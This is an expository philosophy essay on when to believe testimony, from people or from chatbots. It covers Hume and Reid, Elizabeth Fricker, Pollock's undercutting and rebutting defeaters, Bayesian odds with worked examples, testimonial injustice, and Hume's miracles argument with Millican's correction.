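# Trusting AI claims and trusting people: how reliability decides whom to believe

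## What does it mean to believe something on another's word?

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean a claim that someone offers to others as true and that they may believe on the speaker's word. Witnesses in court give testimony, but so does nearly everyone else. A woman knows her own date of birth from her parents, or from a certificate filled in by a clerk. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to his hotel and follows the directions is also relying on testimony. Most of what people know of history, science and one another reaches them this way. According to Gelfert's encyclopedia article *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers accept that testimony gives knowledge but disagree about how and when it does.

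Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, people have also taken many claims from chatbots, programs that answer typed questions using a large language model (a system trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word). The philosopher P.D. Magnus asks in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) whether readers should believe a chatbot's output without confirming it elsewhere. He thinks testimony is the closest match to that output among the traditional sources of knowledge, which also include perception, memory and inference, though he denies that chatbots have beliefs in the usual sense or can be sincere. The match is close enough that the same three questions arise with people and with machines: whom to believe by default, what one commits oneself to by declining to believe, and how to judge a claim one cannot check.

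### Hume and Reid

Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer needs evidence that a speaker is reliable before she may believe him. They are called reductionists because they think the right to believe testimony reduces to ordinary perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives that someone said something, remembers how such reports turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true too. David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in *Of Miracles* (1748). He argued that nobody can see a connection between a report and the fact it describes just by thinking about it. People learn from experience that others mostly remember tolerably well, incline towards the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without that discovery, Hume wrote, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony". Confidence should therefore vary with the experience behind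 it. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave a person doubtful, while a hundred against one give her a fairly strong assurance.

The best argument for demanding evidence before believing someone comes from cases where the hearer has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives two. In the first, someone reads a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In the second, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a man sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and reads in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. He has no particular reason to doubt the report, but he also has no reason to think that these aliens write the truth in their notebooks, and believing them immediately looks foolish. If so, having no reason to doubt a claim does not by itself give someone the right to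 believe it.

Anti-reductionists reply that the absence of such grounds is normally enough. Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, held that people have a "principle of credulity", an inborn disposition "to confide in the veracity of others", as the teaching page *T. Reid's argument* quotes him. He argued that small children are the easiest people to convince, whereas they would be the hardest if trust came from reasoning and experience. Reid also compared testimony with the senses. People believe their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he saw no better reason to demand such proof for testimony, since in his view people naturally tend to tell the truth, tend to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when a speaker deserves no trust.

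The point about children counts strongly against Hume's account of where trust comes from. It is weaker as an argument about what adults may believe, since even an inborn habit can need justification once a person is old enough to ask for it. C.A.J. Coady's 1992 argument has worried reductionists more. Suppose a hearer wants to establish that people generally tell the truth. She checks what Alice told her by asking Bill. To find out whether Bill is reliable she asks Carly, and to check Carly she must either go back to Alice or find a fourth person, and so on without end. She could try to check the facts herself, but nobody has the time or resources to confirm more than a small fraction of what others have told her about medicine, biology or the past. So if knowledge from testimony required independent evidence that testimony is reliable, hardly anyone would have such knowledge. Since people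 plainly do have it, they must be able to get it without that evidence.

### Fricker's hearer, who keeps watch

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees with Coady that nobody can check testimony as a whole from the outside, partly because children acquire a language and a picture of the world by trusting the adults around them. But she thinks a hearer never needs to do so. The hearer needs to know only whether this speaker deserves trust about this utterance. For that, the speaker must be sincere, and he must be competent on the point, meaning that if he sincerely asserted it on this occasion, it would be true. A hearer can often learn these ordinary facts from the speaker's record, his circumstances or the subject he is talking about, without taking his word for anything, and then the reason for trusting him isn't circular.

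This is still reductionism, but a local kind that requires much less than proof that people in general are honest. Fricker's hearer monitors speakers rather than vetting them. She stays alert, mostly without noticing it, for signs that something is off, and would respond if there were any. While she does this, she may assume by default that a speaker is sincere. She may also assume competence by default on matters where people are nearly always right, such as their own names, where they work and what they had for breakfast. On subjects where people often go wrong, she can't assume competence and has to know something specific about the speaker's abilities and situation.

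Critics raise two objections to Fricker's view. The first is that a traveller who asks a passer-by for his hotel knows next to nothing about that person, or about how honestly people in that city answer such questions, yet still seems perfectly right to believe the answer. Defenders reply that the setting itself supplies evidence. The second objection is empirical. Fricker supposes that expert deceivers are few and that a liar's manner very often gives him away. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, reviewed the psychology of lie detection and concluded that monitoring speakers yields beliefs about as reliable as trusting them blindly, though some researchers read the evidence differently. If Michaelian is right, his criticism applies mainly to watching faces and voices, which is of little use. The other half of Fricker's proposal, that the allowance should depend on the subject,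 survives better because it requires no skill at spotting liars.

Part of this dispute is about how much assessment a right to believe spares the hearer. Some anti-reductionists also require her to watch for reasons to doubt. Fricker replies that a right to presume a speaker trustworthy excuses the hearer from assessing him, and that a hearer who must constantly watch for bad signs has not been excused from that work.

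Default trust here means the policy of believing what a source says unless a particular reason against it appears. People on both sides of the dispute between Hume and Reid can follow this policy. Reid's followers think it needs no backing. Someone who agrees with Hume can adopt it towards a class of speakers whose record justifies it, and Fricker adopts it for everyday matters, such as what someone had for breakfast, while staying alert for reasons to doubt the speaker. We can therefore ask whether default trust in any source, human or not, is sensible on a given subject without first settling that dispute.

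### Relying on something and trusting someone

"Trust" can also mean more than a policy about what to believe. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because trust depends on their good will. Shoppers can rely on a grocer's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves, even if he cares nothing for them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Those who trust, Baier wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". (*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers tended to drop "let down" and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal.) Reliance, then, means counting on something to perform as expected, without thinking that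 it owes one anything. Interpersonal trust means counting on someone as a person whom one can hold to account, so that failure is a betrayal and not only a disappointment. Default trust can go with either. Magnus believes an online shop's page when it lists a product as out of stock, and would not be shocked to find the page wrong. Some philosophers hold that a speaker's assurance gives the hearer a further kind of reason to believe, which no stock list could give.

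### Reliability, honesty and confidence

Reliability is how often a source is right on a given kind of question under given conditions. A reliability figure means very little unless both are specified. Fricker gives the example of a person who is notoriously inaccurate about many things but can still tell you whether she has a headache. Conversely, a generally trustworthy person is a worse informant about a matter in which she is emotionally involved, or about something she saw in misleading circumstances. Hume noticed that country people, though presumably sound on other topics, would report that two young people of equal rank were going to marry after seeing them together twice. Sensible people didn't believe such reports until they had better evidence.

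Magnus makes the same point about chatbots but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. He argues that a single percentage of true answers would not make sense, because the rate depends on the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and because engineers may have changed the system since the reader last used it. He therefore sets the statistics aside and asks what other grounds a reader might have for belief. But people's reliability also varies by topic and circumstance, and we don't conclude that it can't be measured. The variation is a reason to measure reliability separately for each kind of question and each version of a system, and to be wary of applying a figure from one to another.

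Honesty is different from reliability. A sincere speaker can be wrong, and Fricker thinks honest error is harder to catch than lying because the speaker's manner gives no sign of it. Someone who tries to lie but is mistaken about the facts can tell the truth by accident. Reliability depends only on how often the claims are true, so one can ask about the reliability of a thermometer, or of a chatbot even if Magnus is right that it has no real sincerity.

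Reliability is also different from confidence, the degree of certainty with which a source states its claims. Hume observed that people become suspicious of a witness who hesitates, and also of one who uses "too violent asseverations", meaning overly forceful declarations that something is true. A source's confident tone is useful to a hearer only if its confident claims turn out true more often than its other claims.

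### Putting numbers on a report

Belief comes in degrees. "A wise man", in Hume's phrase, "proportions his belief to the evidence", and Hume did the proportioning by subtracting the smaller number of observations from the larger. The modern method uses credences. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and Bayes' rule gives the change that a new piece of evidence should make to it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

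odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a hearer has a credence of 20% in a claim. She asks a source that says yes 90% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, and the source says yes. Her prior odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 90 / 10, or 9, so her new odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, which is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%.

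Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 claims like this one, 20 are true and 80 are false. The source says yes to 18 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones, so 18 of its 26 yeses are right, or 69%. A source that is right nine times in ten would leave the hearer 90% sure if true and false claims were equally common. Here false claims outnumber true ones by four to one, so even a 10% error rate on the false ones produces a fair number of mistaken yeses.

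The formula also separates what the hearer already had reason to think about the claim from what the speaker's testimony adds, as Fricker wanted. When a reliable person says something incredible, she advises using the estimate of his trustworthiness that one had before he spoke, and not lowering it because the claim is hard to believe. In the formula, the starting odds already reflect how incredible the claim is, so lowering the likelihood ratio for that reason would count the same doubt twice. Hume gives the case of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Nothing in the prince's experience resembled frost, so his starting odds were very low and only very strong testimony could have persuaded him. The prince was wrong about frost, but Hume thought he reasoned justly.

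If a source says yes equally often whether the claim is true or false, its likelihood ratio is 1. The hearer who began at 20% stays at 20% after consulting such a source, whatever the answer.

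## Is declining to trust a conclusion the same as calling it wrong?

If a man tells a woman that a claim is true and she leaves her credence at 20%, she has declined to trust his conclusion. She hasn't said that he is wrong, though he may take it that way. She can believe the claim, disbelieve it (believe that it is false), or suspend judgement, which means doing neither. Most people suspend judgement on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. If a friend insists that it is even and they don't take his word for it, nobody would conclude that they think it is odd.

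The American philosopher John Pollock thought that suspending judgement is sometimes the only reasonable attitude. In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), he imagined two equally reliable friends. Smith says that it is raining outside, and Jones says not to believe him because it is a fine sunny day. Someone with no other evidence about the weather should then believe "neither that it is raining nor that it is not". If she said she had no better reason to expect rain than sun but had chosen to believe it was raining, nobody would regard her as rational.

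Suspending judgement doesn't require a credence of exactly 50%. Pollock recommended it even for a lottery with a million tickets, one of which will win. He denied that a ticket holder may believe outright that her ticket will lose, although the probability is 99.9999%. He argued that if the prize is a billion dollars and a ticket costs one dollar, she ought to buy one, since a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars is worth a thousand dollars on average. But someone who believed that the ticket would lose would have no reason to pay anything for it. Other philosophers, including Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery example, think she may believe of any single ticket that it will lose. On either view, a hearer who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true thinks it improbable but does not yet believe that it is false.

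### Red lights and gaps in proofs

Someone who sees an object that looks red has a reason to believe it is red. Pollock called such reasons defeasible, meaning that they support a conclusion until further information removes that support. Suppose she learns that red lights are shining on the object, and that they can make things look red when they aren't. She should stop inferring the object's colour from its looks. But the lights give her no reason to think it is some other colour, because a red object would look red under them too.

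Pollock called this an undercutting reason, which is a reason to think that a piece of evidence does not support a claim. It is not evidence that the claim is false. A rebutting reason is a reason to think that the claim is false. If the person who painted the object said she had used white paint, her word would be a rebutting reason.

Testimony works the same way. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock has an ornithologist called Herbert tell someone that not all swans are white. Simon, whom she regards as very reliable, then tells her that Herbert is incompetent. She has no reason to doubt that Herbert made the claim, and no new reason to think that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. She has only lost the reason that Herbert's word gave her to believe the claim.

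The difference is even clearer in mathematics. Suppose a student calculates n² + n + 41 for every whole number n from 0 to 39, finds that each result is prime, and presents this as a proof that the formula always gives a prime. A reader objects that forty cases don't cover the rest. Her objection leaves the claim neither proved nor refuted. To refute it, she needs a number for which the formula fails, such as 40, since 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41.

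Suppose the student had calculated n² + n for the same forty numbers, found that each result was even, and concluded that n² + n is always even. His proof would have the same gap, but this theorem is true, because n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. Since the same gap can occur in arguments for both true and false claims, a reader who finds it still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

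Strictly speaking, nothing can undercut a valid proof, because nobody can consistently accept its premises and deny its conclusion. But most people who believe a theorem haven't worked through the proof. They believe it because a mathematician published a proof and others seem to have checked it, and the discovery of a gap undercuts that reason. What they should think next depends on what else they know. A mathematician who was 90% sure of a conjecture before anyone claimed to have proved it can return to about 90% when she finds a gap in the proof. She will refuse to call it a theorem and still bet on it. (If she thinks so able an attempt would probably have succeeded had the conjecture been true, she may go a little lower, but then she is drawing a further inference from the failure.)

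The textbook chapter *Truth, Knowledge, and Reasonable Belief* recommends changing one's mind in response to a rebutting reason and suspending judgement in response to an undercutting one. This is a fair first guide, but it has exceptions. Smith and Jones each give a hearer a rebutting reason against the other's claim, yet the hearer should suspend judgement. Someone who hears from a known liar that it is raining has an undercutting reason, but should go on believing it if they also see people coming in with wet umbrellas.

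Undercutting can also be partial. McGrath notes in *Undercutting Defeat* that defeat includes reducing a belief's support as well as removing that support entirely. For example, the lights may be only faintly red, or Herbert may be careless but not incompetent.

Scott Sturgeon has argued that undercutting reasons have force only when combined with a further belief about what one's original belief rests on, whereas rebutting reasons have force without one. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this and defends Pollock. Whoever is right, it makes sense to ask what a belief rests on before giving it up. Someone who bought the object in daylight and remembers its colour still has good reason for their belief about its colour after learning about the red lights.

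### Three sources and a credence of 20%

Probabilities make the distinction exact. Suppose a hearer starts with a credence of 20% in a claim, then consults one of three sources. The table gives her resulting credence for each source. As before, her new odds are her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

| How often the source says yes | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Credence after a yes | Credence after a no |
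|---|---|---|---|
| 90% when true, 10% when false | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| 50% when true, 50% when false | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 30% when true, 60% when false | 0.5 | 11% | 30% |

Only a source like the one in the bottom row lowers her credence by saying yes. Of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. This source says yes to 6 of the true ones and 48 of the false ones, so only 6 of its 54 yeses, or about 11%, are right. A salesman who earns a bonus for selling the worst models might be such a source, in which case his recommendation would be evidence against the model he recommends.

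A source can be wrong most of the time without being like the salesman. Suppose a man says yes to all 100 claims, 80 of which are false. He says yes whether a claim is true or false, so his likelihood ratio is 1, and a hearer who starts out 20% confident in a claim should stay there. Someone who heard only that he is wrong four times in five might decide to believe the opposite of whatever he says. They would be right 80% of the time, but only because 80% of the claims were false to begin with.

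So a source's poor record isn't enough by itself to justify calling a claim wrong. That requires either a source who says yes more often when such claims are false than when they are true, or separate evidence, like the number 40 in the student's theorem.

A hearer may also learn that a source is unreliable after she has believed him. Suppose she thought a man was the reliable source in the top row, so his report raised her confidence in the claim to 69%. If she then learns that he was guessing, she should go back to 20%. That fall of 49 points only removes what his report had added, though it feels like the effect of strong evidence against the claim. If she learns instead that he was merely less reliable than she thought, and says yes to 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, she should settle at about 27%. Learning that a report is weaker evidence than she supposed should never take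 her below where she began, unless the source turns out to be like the salesman.

### Why declining sounds like denial

Declining to trust a conclusion can be mistaken for calling it wrong, partly because of how we talk. "I don't believe it's raining" usually means "I believe it isn't raining", so a person who uses the most natural words to say she has suspended judgement sounds as if she is denying something.

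The bigger problem is that people mostly decline to believe things that were improbable to begin with. Suppose a neighbour who says whatever comes into his head tells a woman in the middle of a city that there was a wolf in her garden last night. She gives his word no weight and says there was no wolf. If he had told her there was a cat, she would have given his word just as little weight but still thought there probably was one, because there is one most nights.

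She treats the neighbour the same way in both cases. Her denial of the wolf comes entirely from her prior (her credence before the report), which she based on what she already knew about wolves and cities. To find the source of such a doubt, she can ask what she would have said about wolves in the garden if he had said nothing. If her answer is the same, the doubt doesn't come from his unreliability.

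This matters when the two people argue. The neighbour may defend himself by showing that he is more reliable than she thinks, but a claim that started at a probability of one in a million will still be very improbable after a report with a likelihood ratio of 9. Or she may attack his character, when her real reason for doubting the claim is that wolves don't live there.

### Attacking the speaker

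People who discount a claim because of who made it can be accused of arguing ad hominem, which means attacking the speaker when they should be answering his argument. The accusation doesn't fit when the speaker has offered only his word, because there is no argument to answer and the strength of the evidence depends on his reliability. The accusation is more serious when he has given an argument.

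Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, explains the difference in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener, Arthur, sensibly believes the geologist far more readily. Then both present full, equally good technical cases, and Arthur checks the references and finds them sound. Yudkowsky argues that if Arthur knows enough to follow the reasoning, the geologist now has at best a minor advantage.

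The reason is that an expert's opinion is evidence at one remove. If a claim is true there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because they meet those arguments. Yudkowsky compares this to a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and she learns nothing more about the pavement from being told that it is also night. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way,

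P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

where the vertical bar means "given". Someone who has the whole argument and can assess it has no further use for the expert's opinion, and no excuse for dismissing the argument because of who gave it.

But hardly anyone is in that position with a difficult subject. Yudkowsky himself says that a technical argument Arthur can't follow is only impressive noise to him, so he has to rely on the speaker's authority. Good experts are also more likely to know of evidence against a claim, which a hearer can't discover just by examining the evidence they gave. And judging how strong a step in an argument is may take intuition that comes from thirty years in the field. In all these cases the source's reliability still matters, and asking about it isn't a fallacy. The greater danger is that people misjudge which case they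 are in and reject an expert's conclusion because they found a flaw in an argument they only half understood.

Even when it is fair to discount a speaker, doing so doesn't support the opposite conclusion. In *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky uses the example of flying saucer cults. Human silliness would produce these cults whether or not aliens had visited the Earth, so the cults aren't evidence that aliens haven't visited. He adds that if someone were wrong about 99.99% of yes-or-no questions, others could be right 99.99% of the time by reversing her answers. To be wrong that consistently, she would need excellent evidence and the ability to reason well from it.

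That is true of a source that is almost always wrong, which nobody should expect to find by chance, but milder cases are more common. The salesman with a bonus has the knowledge and the motive to mislead, and a person he has deceived will sincerely repeat his errors. So a hearer can sometimes treat a yes as evidence for no. To do so, she has to show that the source tends to be wrong on this kind of question, and showing that he is foolish or unpleasant isn't enough.

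### What declining costs

Declining to trust a good source can lead to more mistakes when a person has to act, even though suspending judgement commits her to no false claim. With the source that says yes to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, someone who ignores its answers will leave each of the 100 claims at a 20% chance of being true. If she has to act, she will treat them all as false and be wrong about the 20 true ones. Someone who acts on the source's answers will wrongly reject 2 true claims and wrongly accept 8 false ones, for a total of 10 mistakes, half as many.

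She might reply that false beliefs are worse than missed truths. Sometimes they are, and then she should demand a higher credence before acting on a claim. But she still has to consider the source to know whether the claim reaches that level. If she keeps her credence at 20% when the evidence supports 69%, she has misjudged the evidence, whatever she goes on to do.

Pollock insisted on separating what to believe from what to do. Someone choosing between two picnic sites with equally good points should pick one at random, since either is better than no picnic. A doctor whose evidence is evenly split between two diseases shouldn't pick one at random and treat it, because both might be harmless if left alone, while the wrong treatment could make the patient much worse. Both should suspend judgement, but they should act differently because the consequences of a wrong choice differ. Doing nothing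 is also an action, however, and if the untreated diseases were deadly and the treatments mild, the same doctor with the same evidence would have to choose a treatment.

### The insult of not being believed

Refusing to believe a person can also insult them. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *What Is It to Believe Someone?* (1979) that it is "an insult and it may be an injury not to be believed". J.L. Austin had earlier said that refusing to accept someone's "I know" insults him in a special way. Hazlett (2017) argues that this is insulting because a person who tells somebody something presupposes that she is credible, and a hearer who refuses her word can show that he doubts her credibility.

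Malcolm argues in *How to Insult and Compliment a Testifier* that whether refusing to believe someone is insulting depends on the hearer's reasons. Suppose a friend says that your team is playing on 7 September. He saw the date on the website yesterday, but you looked this morning and know that the match has moved to the 8th. You can tell him he is wrong without insulting him, since he formed his belief responsibly and meant to be truthful. Now suppose another friend tells you that einsteinium is a synthetic element. You have no opinion about einsteinium, but you don't take his word for it because you have caught him making up facts to sound clever. Malcolm thinks that you have insulted him, even though your doubt is reasonable and what he said is true. Malcolm allows that the offence can be slight, as with a journalist known for inventing stories.

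Saying that a claim is wrong therefore tends to hurt less than declining to trust the person who made it, even though it denies more. Telling the first friend that he has the wrong date denies his claim. Declining to take the second friend's word denies nothing about einsteinium, but it hurts more because the reason concerns him. People who want to be polite may therefore say "I think that's wrong" when they only doubt the speaker. Some undercutting reasons give no offence, though. "You saw it under red lights" undercuts a report without criticizing the person who made it.

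Refusing to believe someone can be worse than an insult. Miranda Fricker, a different philosopher from Elizabeth Fricker, introduced the term "testimonial injustice" in 2007 for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice, for instance about her race or sex. This wrongs the speaker in her capacity as someone who knows things. Fricker accepts some generalisations about speakers, since a hearer who knows nothing about a particular person has to rely on them. It is reasonable, for example, to assume that a family doctor is reliable about medicine. The injustice lies in giving a speaker less credibility than her actual reliability warrants.

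For the same reason, the hearer loses too. Suppose a woman is right as often as the source that should raise his credence from 20% to 69%. If he gives her word no weight because she is a woman, he wrongs her and also stays at 20% on a claim that is probably true. A hearer who discounts someone because her record on the subject is poor may hurt her feelings, but he makes neither mistake. The hurt a refusal would cause is not evidence for the claim, but it is a reason to be tactful about one's doubts and to make sure they have a basis.

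### Refusing an AI system's word

Ignoring a thermometer doesn't wrong it, and it isn't obvious that ignoring a chatbot is any different. But *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that people treat the two differently. They only check a thermometer for accuracy, whereas they argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed by evasive answers, much as they would with a human informant. Yet when a chatbot produces a statement that it finds a problem interesting, the same people won't even consider whether this is true. Petruzella thinks this has the structure of testimonial injustice, because people discount the statement based on the kind of speaker it comes from, and would do so whatever the statement's content.

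Petruzella stops short of claiming that AI systems suffer an injustice. They aren't members of an oppressed social group, and as far as anyone knows they don't experience disbelief as a harm. The lack of harm may not settle the matter, because the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, whom Petruzella cites, holds that a hearer who downgrades a speaker's word out of prejudice does her an injustice whether or not she suffers from it. But Goldberg was writing about people, to whom hearers plainly have obligations. To extend his account to chatbots, someone would have to show that anyone owes them anything, which is the question at issue.

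It is also reasonable to treat a chatbot's statements about history differently from its statements about its own feelings. Its statements about history derive from texts by people who used methods that tend to find the truth, and readers can check them. Its statements about feelings derive from descriptions of human feelings, which give it no knowledge of its own states. Petruzella replies that human reports of feelings have no outside check either, and that researchers might find indirect checks for AI systems, such as whether the reports stay consistent over time or match activity inside the system. That is a reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't show that such reports deserve much weight now. It isn't prejudice to give a source less weight on a subject because it can know little about it.

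Petruzella is more persuasive about denials. Training shapes both a chatbot's statement that it has feelings and its statement that it has none, yet people often explain away the first as a product of training and take the second at face value. If a system would produce the same sentence whether or not it had feelings, the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1, whether it affirms or denies them. The training is an undercutting reason, like the red lights, so anyone who concludes that the system has no feelings needs other grounds.

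Refusing to believe a person often wrongs them, but refusing to believe an AI system does not, unless it turns out that AI systems can be wronged. A reader can demand a chatbot's evidence for every sentence and then look it all up anyway, which would offend a friend. Ignoring a reliable AI system still leads to mistakes, however. A doctor who ignores a diagnostic program will make just as many avoidable errors as if she had ignored an equally reliable colleague.

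## How far should an uncertain report move a belief?

A doctor who knows how often a diagnostic program is right can work out how much weight to give it. Most people don't know how reliable most of their sources are. A reader who doesn't know a reporter, for example, has to judge the reporter and the claim together, and the claim is part of the evidence about the reporter's reliability.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) modelled reports from scientific instruments that may be unreliable in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, and their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) also covers witnesses. In the model, a source either tracks the truth, giving a yes to every true claim and a no to every false one, or is a randomiser, giving a yes with a fixed probability whether or not the claim is true. The hearer doesn't know which kind of source it is.

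Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the source tracks the truth, and that a randomiser would say yes half the time. Then

P(yes | claim is true) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

P(yes | claim is false) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

and the likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. A single yes is worth exactly as much as one from a source that she knows to be right 80% of the time. The difference is that her opinion of this source can change too.

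If she gives a claim a credence of 50%, a yes raises her odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and her credence to 80%. Her trust in the source (her credence that it tracks the truth) stays at 60%. In 1,000 such cases, the source tracks the truth in 600 and says yes in the 300 of those where the claim is true. In the other 400 it answers at random and says yes 200 times. So 300 of the 500 yeses, or 60%, come from a source that tracks the truth.

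Now suppose she gives a claim only a 1% chance of being true. It is true in 10 of the 1,000 cases, so the truth-tracking sources say yes 6 times. The randomisers say yes 200 times and are right in 2 of those cases. Of the 206 yeses, 8 are right and 6 come from a source that tracks the truth. A yes therefore raises her credence in the claim from 1% to about 4% and lowers her trust in the source from 60% to about 3%.

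Her belief in the claim rises while her trust in the person who made it falls, because a randomiser says yes to improbable claims far more often than a truth-tracking source does. In general, her trust falls when the claim was less probable beforehand than a yes from a randomiser, and rises when it was more probable. If the source had told her something she already believed at 90%, her trust would have risen to 73%.

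She should weigh the report by the 60% trust she had before she heard it, as Elizabeth Fricker advised. The 3% applies to the next thing the source tells her on another subject. If that is an ordinary claim with a prior of 50%, a yes from the source will raise her belief only to about 51%.

That is a harsh penalty for one strange claim, partly because the model is crude. Real experts make mistakes and are still worth listening to, but in the model a single proven mistake shows that the source was a randomiser all along. The model suits a new source better than a familiar one, which the hearer can judge by its record.

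### Miracles and lottery tickets

In "Of Miracles", a section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume applied similar reasoning to a man who says he saw a dead person come back to life. Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the man was lying or mistaken, or that the event had happened, and would "always reject the greater miracle". His maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. The claim at 1% fails this test, because the probability of a yes to a false claim is 20%.

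In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) credits Hume with noticing what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, in which people attend to the latest evidence and forget how rare the thing was to begin with. Millican gives the example of a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that is right 99.9% of the time. In a population of a billion, the test correctly identifies 999 people with the condition and wrongly identifies 999,999 without it, so someone who tests positive has about a one in a thousand chance of having it.

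Richard Price, who replied to Hume in 1767, held that improbability makes no difference. If a witness is wrong once in ten times, Price argued, his word makes whatever he reports 90% probable. This is plainly wrong about the genetic test. But there are cases where Price is right and Hume's maxim fails badly. Millican imagines a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a careless newspaper clerk who prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time and otherwise prints another number at random. A woman reads that her ticket has won. The chance of an error was 1% and her chance of winning was 0.1%, so Hume's maxim tells her not to believe the paper. Yet she should be 99% sure:

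P(her number won and the clerk printed it) = 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099

P(another number won and the clerk printed hers) = 0.999 × 0.01 × 1/999 = 0.00001

The true report is 99 times as probable as the false one. Hume overlooked the number of ways a report can be false. A genetic test can give only one wrong result, but the clerk can give any of 999 wrong numbers, so most of his errors would not have produced hers. Millican therefore revises the maxim to say that testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if testimony of that kind would falsely report that particular event less often than the event happens.

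The same correction works in Bovens and Hartmann's model. If the source names a winning ticket, and a randomiser would pick any of the thousand numbers with equal probability, the hearer should be 60% confident in the number and keep her trust in the source at 60%. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about lotteries, where an outcome is improbable only because it is so specific. The conclusion doesn't apply to a friend who announces that his own ticket has won, because someone who invents a lottery result doesn't choose the number at random.

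Hume did go on to ask how often people make false reports of miracles in particular. He pointed to their love of surprise and wonder, and to religious believers who knowingly tell a false story for the sake of a holy cause. In the model, an unreliable source would then say yes to a miracle more than half the time. If it does so 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.7, and a report raises the probability of a 1% claim to only 2.6%. Millican finds this part of the essay stronger than the maxim, though it depends on facts about human psychology. He also points out that a Christian can agree with Hume that the dead normally stay dead, but disagree about whether God once made an exception. Neither of them can work out how probable that exception was by counting ordinary deaths.

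### When the surprising report is true

This way of reasoning is unfair to people who bring surprising but true reports. Hume's Indian prince heard accurate accounts of frost. If he had reasoned like the hearer with the 1% claim, he would have concluded that frost probably didn't exist and that the travellers were almost certainly unreliable. If everyone reasoned this way, it is hard to see how news of a discovery could ever spread.

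One reply is that a hearer has to choose a policy before she knows which reports are true. If she believed all 206 yes answers to claims with a 1% prior probability, she would accept 8 true reports and 198 false ones. If she doesn't believe them, she still takes each report into account, because her credence in the claim rises from 1% to about 4%. That may be enough to make the claim worth checking, and the prince could have sent someone north to look.

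Lost trust can also be regained. McGrew argues that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" the credibility that one of them lost by saying something improbable. If a second and a third traveller describe ice without having spoken to the first, their reports are evidence that he is trustworthy as well as that his story is true.

But both replies assume that the prior was reasonable. A hearer who starts at 10% instead of 1% would reach 31% after the same report, and her trust would fall to 23% instead of 3%. The prince had seen a lot of water, but only in a hot country, so he had less reason than he supposed to be sure how it behaves in the cold. People who are confident and wrong will lose trust in the people who could correct them, and they can't detect the mistake from the calculation. The best protection is to ask, before distrusting someone for a strange claim, how much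 one knew about the subject.

One strange story also damages a witness's credibility much less than several do. McGrew's earlier paper *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses Henry, who tells one tall tale after another about unconnected events. Each story supports only its own event, but they all support the hypothesis that Henry is a liar. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, when a source says yes to a claim the hearer thought 1% likely, her credence rises to 4%. If the same source then says yes to a second, unrelated claim that she also thought 1% likely, her credence in the first drops back to about 1%. A witness who reports a single extraordinary event gives no such reason for doubt.

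### What agreement is worth

Suppose five independent sources, each with a 60% chance of tracking the truth, all say yes to the 1% claim. Independence here means that, given whether the claim is true, one source's answer doesn't change what the others are likely to say. Their likelihood ratios therefore multiply, giving 4⁵ = 1,024. The hearer's odds go from 1/99 to 1,024/99, or a credence of about 91%. Her trust in each source ends at 68%, up from 60%. After only the first yes, her trust in that source had fallen to 3%. The testimony also passes Hume's test easily, because five such sources would all say yes to a false claim only 0.03% of the time.

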